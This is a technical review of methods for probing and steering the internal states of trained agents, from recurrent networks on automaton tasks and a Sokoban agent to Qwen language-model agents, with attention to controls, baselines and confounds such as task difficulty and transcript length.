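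Permutation structure does not make failure certain either. In workflow_reconcile, a running balance has to be zero at the end, and one "hold" symbol leaves every state unchanged. An agent can bring the balance to zero and then use the hold symbol to keep it there on the steps it controls. Adding a hold symbol to mod_5 raised average reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from +0.17 to +0.27. The gap may understate the improvement in state tracking, because holding the automaton in one state raises the majority baseline.

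Occasional information about the state helped more. Allchin added to each observation a symbol that identified the new state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. If there is one possible symbol per state, the symbol would be correct 28% of the time on mod_5, compared with 20% by chance. Agents that received it earned 0.90, with a probe gap of +0.38. Adding a loss for predicting the symbol raised these to 0.93 and +0.47. Even weak hints may let a network correct errors that would otherwise persist.

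### Why permutation automata might be hard to learn

Allchin's candidate explanation generalises the earlier point about parity, where a single later random symbol can hide the effect of an early action from the final reward. Suppose the agent controls each step with probability $c$, and a random symbol shrinks the differences in expected success between states to at most a fraction $\sigma$ of their previous size. With $s$ steps still to come, the expected learning signal for an action is at most

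$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c+(1-c)\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $B$ limits how strongly a single choice can affect the network's weights. On parity, $\sigma$ is 0, so with $c = 0.5$ the limit halves with every further step and falls by a factor of about 1,000 over ten steps. The result assumes a permutation automaton with $\sigma$ below 1 and broadcast credit. It also assumes that the agent's later choices depend neither on the early action nor on any symbol that follows it, which is true of an agent choosing at random but need not remain true as it learns.

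The bound therefore describes an obstacle near the start of training but does not prove that learning is impossible. Late actions still get a clear signal, and learning from them can change the memory that the network uses at every step. Allchin also hasn't shown that his trained agents satisfy the assumptions.

The experiment with extra reward for moving to more promising states supports the explanation. The probe gap on both mod_3 (+0.35) and parity was about as large as for agents taught the state. Immediate feedback on actions evidently removed much of the obstacle.

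By Allchin's own calculation, the current state's influence on the outcome roughly halves with each random symbol on the mod_k tasks, but this doesn't explain why mod_11 is so much harder than mod_3. The explanation also largely fails for the 20 perception gaps outside the permutation group, where the state's influence on the outcome persists.

### Does the agent use the state?

A readable state may play no part in the agent's decisions. To test this, a researcher can change the features so that the probe reads a different state, and see whether the action changes accordingly. In one simple version of this test, the edit is

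$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{true}}),$$

where $w_{\text{true}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ are the probe's weights for the true state and the substitute, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Suppose the count on a parity task is odd with one step left, so the agent would pick 1. After an edit towards "even", an agent that uses this information should pick 0.

Any large enough disturbance might change the action, so the test needs a control. Allchin compares each edit with an edit of equal size in a random direction. He counts how often the agent's preferred action changes to the one that the automaton's rules predict for the new state:

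| Agents | Edit along the probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven policies trained with a loss that teaches the state | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Five reward-only policies on ends_with_101 | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |

The first row is good evidence that these seven policies respond to the state, although their actions often failed to change as predicted. Of the five reward-only policies, three responded more to the edits than to random ones, and two did not. The state was readable in this task, but only some of the policies show signs of using it.

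An agent can play ends_with_101 optimally by following the countdown alone and picking 1, 0 and 1 on the last three steps. The countdown is also enough for ends_with_1000. The weak response on ends_with_101 is therefore less surprising, since a policy that ignores the state could be perfect, and one that responds to it may have learned a roundabout strategy. Parity or mod_5 would be a better test of reward-only agents, because good play on those tasks depends on the state.

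Other controls are possible besides a random direction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares edits to a world model's memory with no edit, random edits and edits towards the wrong target. It also requires the edit to produce the intended sequence of later states as well as change the immediate output. For an automaton agent, the equivalent would be to edit the memory once and check whether the agent's later choices, as well as its next one, fit the new state.

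An edit along a probe's direction may also fail only because the probe found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted without a penalty on their weights tend to find directions that are readable but don't steer the network faithfully. It tests a direction by replacing the component of one example's features along it with the component from another real example, which avoids arbitrarily large edits. In a language model, for instance, the researchers swapped this component between prompts about people born in the 1920s and the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved.

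### Steering an agent in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues used probes to steer a Sokoban agent over whole episodes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent itself (half of the levels) or for a box (the other half). The agent normally chooses the short route. To make it choose the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the features of squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the features of the first square on the long route.

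They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five random probes in the random columns:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
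|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

Edits with random probes also succeeded fairly often, though their success rates varied widely. Some may have disrupted the short route enough that the agent took the only alternative, and the same disruption could explain part of the trained probes' effect. The comparison is cleanest for the box's route in the third layer, where trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and random ones 4.1%.

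The Sokoban result is stronger evidence of use than Allchin has for his reward-only agents, because the edits produced a long sequence of suitable actions. But the Sokoban probes read the agent's own future moves, so the experiment shows that the agent acts on its plan and doesn't test whether an agent uses a latent state it has to infer.

### Removing a direction is a poor test of necessity

Instead of editing the state, a researcher can try to delete it. The usual method removes the component of the features along the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, a vector of length 1:

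$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Jiang shows that the state usually survives an attempt to delete it from the network. Researchers therefore can't conclude, as they often do, that the network needed the state if performance collapses after the deletion, or that it didn't use the state if performance doesn't collapse.

Suppose a network stores a binary state $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the state perfectly. Performance collapses if the rest of the network relies on the first copy, even though the state is still available, but doesn't change if the network uses the state through the second copy.

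Trained networks showed the same pattern. On the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced a Transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe still scored 1.000. On parity, a refitted probe on one network scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. The sizes of the performance drops are less certain, because Jiang reports at most 4.9% on parity in the main text but 19% and 32% for two networks in an appendix. The argument relies on the refitted probes' scores, so this discrepancy doesn't affect it.

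Jiang instead deletes one direction, refits the probe, deletes the new direction, and repeats this until a linear probe scores at chance or he reaches a limit. For comparison, he also deletes the same number of random directions. On parity, GRUs with 128 features lost an average of 60% of their accuracy above chance when he deleted 32 directions this way, and none when he deleted 32 random directions. These GRUs are not agents, but their feature vectors are as long as those of Allchin's agents, so the same test should be feasible on those agents.

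Even this method often leaves some of the state behind. After up to 100 deletions, a new probe on the same GRUs still scored 0.65 on average, where chance is 0.5. In one run of a different network, the deletion brought the probe close to chance, but the network still solved parity. It may have kept the state in a nonlinear form or used information elsewhere.

The objection is weaker when an edit succeeds. If pushing the features towards "even" reliably makes an agent pick the right action for an even count, the agent must be sensitive to that direction, whether or not it stores other copies. But if the edit fails, the agent may be reading another copy, so the two unresponsive policies on ends_with_101 could still be using the state.

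Replacing an agent's entire memory avoids having to find the right direction. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) did this with a recurrent agent that typically needed about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour. Starting the agent with a memory from after it had settled cut this to about 50 steps. Randomising the memory components that the paper's analysis had ranked as most important removed the advantage. A full replacement shows that the memory matters, but because it transfers the whole memory, only more selective edits can show which part the agent uses.

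### Readable states and faster learning

A correlation across many agents is weaker evidence of use than an intervention. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. Its agents see a picture cut into eight movable tiles and must slide them into the right order. The researchers choose a pool of pictures at the start of each training run. A larger pool makes the tiles harder to recognise but doesn't change the rules of the puzzle.

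After training, a linear probe predicted the arrangement of the tiles from the agent's frozen image encoder. Probe accuracy had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of training steps an agent needed to reach 80% success, so agents with more readable features had generally learned faster. The table shows steps in millions and probe accuracy for some of the agents. SAC is a training method that stores and reuses past experience:

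| Agent | 1 picture | 5 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.75, 99.8% | 7.80, 96.4% | 9.73, 87.8% |
| PPO with an encoder pretrained on the same pictures | 0.95, 99.8% | 5.55, 96.8% | 9.17, 89.5% |
| SAC | 0.33, 100% | 0.91, 97.6% | 1.65, 93.3% |
| SAC with an added image-compression loss | 1.13, 99.7% | 5.30, 78.2% | 10.00, 64.8% |

Training stopped at 10 million steps, so 10.00 means that the agent had not reached the target.

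Much of the correlation comes from the number of pictures, since training on more pictures both slows learning and makes the tiles harder to read. Among agents trained on the same number of pictures, those with more readable features still tend to learn faster, but the correlation is much weaker. Calculated from the published averages, it is −0.45 among the eleven agents trained on one picture, −0.28 among those trained on five and −0.58 among those trained on ten.

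The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The probes were applied to the encoders after training, so successful learning may have made the features more readable. Learning can also speed up with almost no difference in the final probe score. With five pictures, pretraining cut the steps PPO needed by 29%, while probe accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

A result that Bush and colleagues report alongside their edits has a similar problem. They saved their Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. As training went on, probes read the agent's plans more accurately, and the agent benefited more from extra time to think before moving. The two measures are strongly correlated, but almost any two measures that improve during training would be.

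Testing whether a readable state helps an agent requires making the state more readable and measuring the change in reward. Allchin's privileged loss comes close to such a test. It barely changed reward on mod_2 and mod_3, where agents already played well, but raised it by 0.43 on mod_11. But the loss also gives the network feedback at every step instead of once per episode, which may help it learn in other ways. A useful control would be an equally frequent loss on something unrelated to the state.

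## Applying the procedure to language-model agents

The agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned one task. A language-model agent starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text. It reads a transcript of the task and acts by adding to it. Allchin tried his method on Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024. He presents this as a feasibility test, separate from his main claims.

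In this version, the transcript presents each step of the automaton as the input and output of a tool. Arbitrary words replace the symbols so that the model can't recognise a familiar arithmetic problem, and the prompt leaves out the automaton's rules. On the steps it controls, the agent answers with one token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes.

### Which token and which layer

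A GRU has one memory vector per step, but a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The closest match to the policy features $h_t$ is the residual stream at the last token before the action, because the model computes the action from it.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the token position. In one of Allchin's checkpoints, balanced accuracy was 0.54 at the last token before the action and 0.81 a few words earlier, at the end of the list of symbols.

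Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, used probes to predict when an agent should compress its transcript and when it needs to recall something no longer in the transcript. They compared probes that read the last token with probes that read an average over all tokens. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The probes using the last token scored 0.83 for compression and 0.77 for recall, while those using the average scored 0.71 and 0.70.

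The best layer also depends on the question. Compression was easiest to predict from the final state, but recall peaked at layer 16 of 32. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed five of their models' 40 layers and usually found the best scores in the middle layers.

The choice of layer, like the penalty on a probe's weights, needs separate validation data. Allchin fits a probe at each layer on one set of episodes, picks a layer using a second set, and scores only that layer on a third.

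### Reasoning text can carry the state

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. On the parity task, such an agent could write "odd so far" or "even so far" after each symbol and read its own note at the next step. A probe placed just after the note would score perfectly, but so would a program that searches the latest note for the word "odd". A probe placed before the note might find nothing, even if the agent is about to work out the answer correctly.

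Allchin avoids the problem by not letting the agent reason in text. The activations then have to carry whatever the agent computes, but the results may not apply to agents that write out their reasoning.

Another option is to read the features before the model writes anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator, to answer a question. They had each of six models answer without tools and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. Probes fitted on 900 questions and tested on 2,250 others reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

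The questions came in three levels of difficulty. AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 even within a single level, so the probe was doing more than telling the levels apart. The information was therefore available before the model wrote any reasoning text. But it concerns a fixed property of the question, so the result doesn't show that a model can track a state that changes during an episode.

### The frozen model as the baseline

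Before any training on the task, a linear probe on the 3B model (3 billion parameters) already had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 on mod_5 with 8 symbols, where chance is 0.20, and 0.75 on parity, where chance is 0.50. Both are about 0.5 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. With 24 symbols, the probe on mod_5 was only 0.09 above chance.

A probe on the trained agent therefore has to be compared with the same probe on the frozen starting model. In Allchin's PPO runs on mod_5 with 8 symbols, the probe was 0.41 above chance on the frozen model and 0.30 to 0.43 above chance after training. Without the frozen model's score, the trained scores would look as if the agents had learned a good deal of the state. Reward didn't improve in any of the three runs, ending at 0.53 of the optimum in two, close to where it began, and falling to 0.27 in the third.

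*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also suggests that much of a trained model's ability is already present in the starting model. It compares a model before and after training on reward, using the same fixed set of features for both. Adding the relevant features to the original model's activations recovered about 80% of the improvement from training.

The frozen model, like an untrained baseline network, should be run on the trained agent's own episodes. This is easy because a transcript is text that any model can take as input.

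Supervised capacity is harder to establish for language models than it was for the GRU. Allchin trained Qwen2.5 models to predict the state using LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network. On mod_5 with 8-symbol episodes, the 3B model's recovery was 0.53, barely above the frozen model's 0.51. Across four model sizes from 1.5B to 14B, recovery on mod_3, mod_5 and mod_7 fell from 0.48–0.62 on 8-symbol episodes to 0.13–0.25 on 24-symbol episodes, where the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

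Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and more extensive training might give better results. But without evidence that the model can hold the state over 24 symbols, a low probe score at that length can't be classified as a perception gap.

### Short episodes are easy to memorise

With 8 symbols and two choices for each, there are only 255 possible sequences before an action. The 3B model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers, enough for a linear probe to separate 255 points under almost any labelling. If the features merely distinguish the sequences, the probe could memorize the state for each one. Splitting by episode doesn't prevent this, because the same sequences occur in both the training and test sets.

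Memorisation could explain part of the probe's 0.61 score on mod_5, and part of the drop at 24 symbols, where there are almost 17 million possible sequences. The probe didn't memorise everything on mod_5, or it would have scored far above 0.61. A researcher could test for memorisation by holding out whole sequences, or by giving each sequence an arbitrary label and measuring how well the probe learns those labels. Allchin reports selectivity of 0.26 to 0.59 for the trained mod_5 agents, but doesn't explain how he assigned the arbitrary labels.

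### Reward ceilings for short memories

Even without a probe, an agent's reward can provide evidence about its memory. Allchin calculates the highest reward available to a policy that remembers only the last $m$ symbols. If an agent reliably earns more than that, it must be using more than the last $m$ symbols.

Parity with three symbols and control at 0.5 is a simple example. Suppose the policy also sees how many steps remain, but doesn't remember who picked the earlier symbols:

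| Memory | Best success rate | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Last symbol | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Last two symbols | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An agent with no memory does best by picking 0 whenever it has control. An agent that remembers one symbol still has to guess the first symbol when it picks the third. If it picks 0 at the first step whenever possible, it can guess correctly 75% of the time, which gives a success rate of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

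For the language model, Allchin used mod_7 with 8 symbols and raised control to 0.8. Random play earns 0.18 of the optimum. The ceiling is 0.71 for a memory of one symbol, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four.

He trained the 3B model with PPO six times. Every run plateaued for a time between 0.47 and 0.68, a level that requires no memory. By the oracle's calculation, an agent that always picks 0 would earn 0.56. Five runs then climbed to peaks of 0.95 to 1.05, where values above 1 are sampling noise, but four of them later collapsed to below random play and the fifth returned to the plateau.

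The highest of many noisy evaluations tends to be an overestimate, but the four peak checkpoints that Allchin re-evaluated still earned 0.86 to 0.96. This is good evidence that they used more than two symbols, but it can't distinguish a memory of four symbols from full tracking, because the two ceilings are only 0.04 apart.

### Probe scores on mod_7

Allchin saved checkpoints in three of the six runs. The table shows all those he probed in one run, a collapsed checkpoint from another, and the frozen model. The probe reads the last token before the action:

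| Checkpoint | Reward | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Iteration 135, plateau | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Iteration 195, peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Iteration 210, peak | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Iteration 225, peak | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Iteration 300, plateau | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Another run, collapsed | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Of the eleven trained checkpoints Allchin probed, only the one at iteration 195 beat the frozen model, although all of these scores are well above chance, which is about 0.14. He concludes that the collapsed policies still encode the state but fail to act on it, which would be a planning gap. He found no agent that earned a high reward while its probe scored at chance.

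Skewed visitation could explain some of these scores. The agent controls 80% of the steps here, so its habits shape the data more than in the GRU experiments. The frozen model's score of 0.87 rescales to 0.85, but the same model scored only 0.49 on mod_7 with 8 symbols when Allchin trained it directly to predict the state. One likely reason for the gap is that the state was easier to guess in the mod_7 agents' own episodes.

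The collapsed policies' reward is also suspicious. An agent that always picks 1 would earn 0.06 of the optimum, exactly what both collapsed checkpoints earned when Allchin re-evaluated them. If that is what they do, 43% of their episodes consist entirely of 1s, and another 38% contain a single 0. A probe could then score well by recognising a few familiar strings, even if the network never computes a remainder.

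Some of the checkpoints may have missed two of the seven states entirely. Allchin gives the chance level as a range from 0.14 to 0.20, and chance balanced accuracy would be 0.20 if only five states occurred. This is only an inference, because he doesn't report which symbols these policies picked.

The drop from 1.00 to 0.46 within 15 iterations may also reflect a change in how the agent plays rather than a sudden loss of the state. Feeding the same random episodes to every checkpoint would help distinguish the two, but Allchin reports no such check for the language model.

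### Task difficulty can pass for a signal about the run

An automaton agent faces the same task in every episode, but language-model agents usually work on many tasks, some much harder than others.

Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs in which two models tried to solve 1,231 programming tasks. The researchers tested the program after every edit. Their probes predicted whether the current program passed the tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, compared with 0.50 on shuffled labels. The probes also did better than chance at predicting the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

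Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task in the same split, so the probes couldn't memorise individual tasks. But a probe could still learn what easy tasks have in common and predict success on new tasks that look easy. In the predictions about future edits, the label often stays the same for 25 steps, because the median run has 52 steps but only two edits. A probe that reads the present program can therefore often predict the later one too.

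Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use an example to show how task difficulty can inflate a failure predictor's AUROC. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score.

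They split the overall score into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that are of the first kind. In their main datasets, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled score says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell apart two runs of the same task.

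They took some of their data from Silva and colleagues, including ten runs by each of two models on the same 500 tasks. They fitted linear probes on the last token after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict whether the run would fail. Within tasks, the average AUROC was about chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A baseline using only transcript length and number of turns beat the best probe on the pooled score for the second model, but was also at chance within tasks.

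These results don't refute the finding about the current program, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome, which may depend on choices the agent has yet to make. The probes' low scores also don't rule out a weak early signal; for the second model, the data could exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. Applying the same within-task comparison to the current program's test results would show how much of Silva and colleagues' score depends on task difficulty.

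### Metadata and surface text

The length of the transcript can also help predict a probe's target. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, and uses a probe to predict a measure of their activations that drops sharply after the first action. On new tasks, the probe explained 85% of the variation in this measure, but the step number alone explained 58%.

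Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs. A language model labelled the points at which an agent needed to compress its transcript or recall something. The table shows the AUROC for different kinds of information:

| Information | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length and turn number | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, turn number and last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
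| Word frequencies, recent transcript | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Hidden state, recent transcript | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Hidden state, full transcript | 0.829 | 0.780 |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison, so the scores for the full transcript differ slightly from those given earlier.

The word-frequency baseline used only the task description and the two most recent exchanges, so comparing it with a hidden state computed from the full transcript would be unfair. When the hidden state is computed from the same recent text, it still does much better. The evidence is strongest for recall, which length barely predicts. It is weaker for compression, where length alone comes within 0.08 of the full hidden state and scores varied by several hundredths between data splits.

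Wang and colleagues took the hidden states from a frozen Qwen3.5-9B model. In their finished system, this model reads the transcript while a different model may be acting. When a different model is acting, a probe can help manage the transcript, but it doesn't show what the acting model represents. The labels are also another model's judgement, whereas anyone can recompute the automaton's state from the symbols.

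### Probes fitted on other models' text

Random play is hard to reproduce in most language-model tasks because random words rarely form a valid action. Researchers often fit probes on conversations written by another model. These data are also off-policy, but the actions in them are not random.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested how well such probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that followed the user's instructions carry over to new kinds of conversation. When Checkervarty fitted a probe on one kind of generated conversation and tested it on the others, the median AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. On real conversations, the medians fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

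These labels describe conversations, not the hidden state of a task, so the figures can't be applied directly to agents. But they show that a probe can work well on one kind of text and perform close to chance on another, even when the label is supposed to mean the same thing in both. A probe fitted on another model's transcripts therefore needs to be tested on the agent's own transcripts, with results reported separately for each kind of task.
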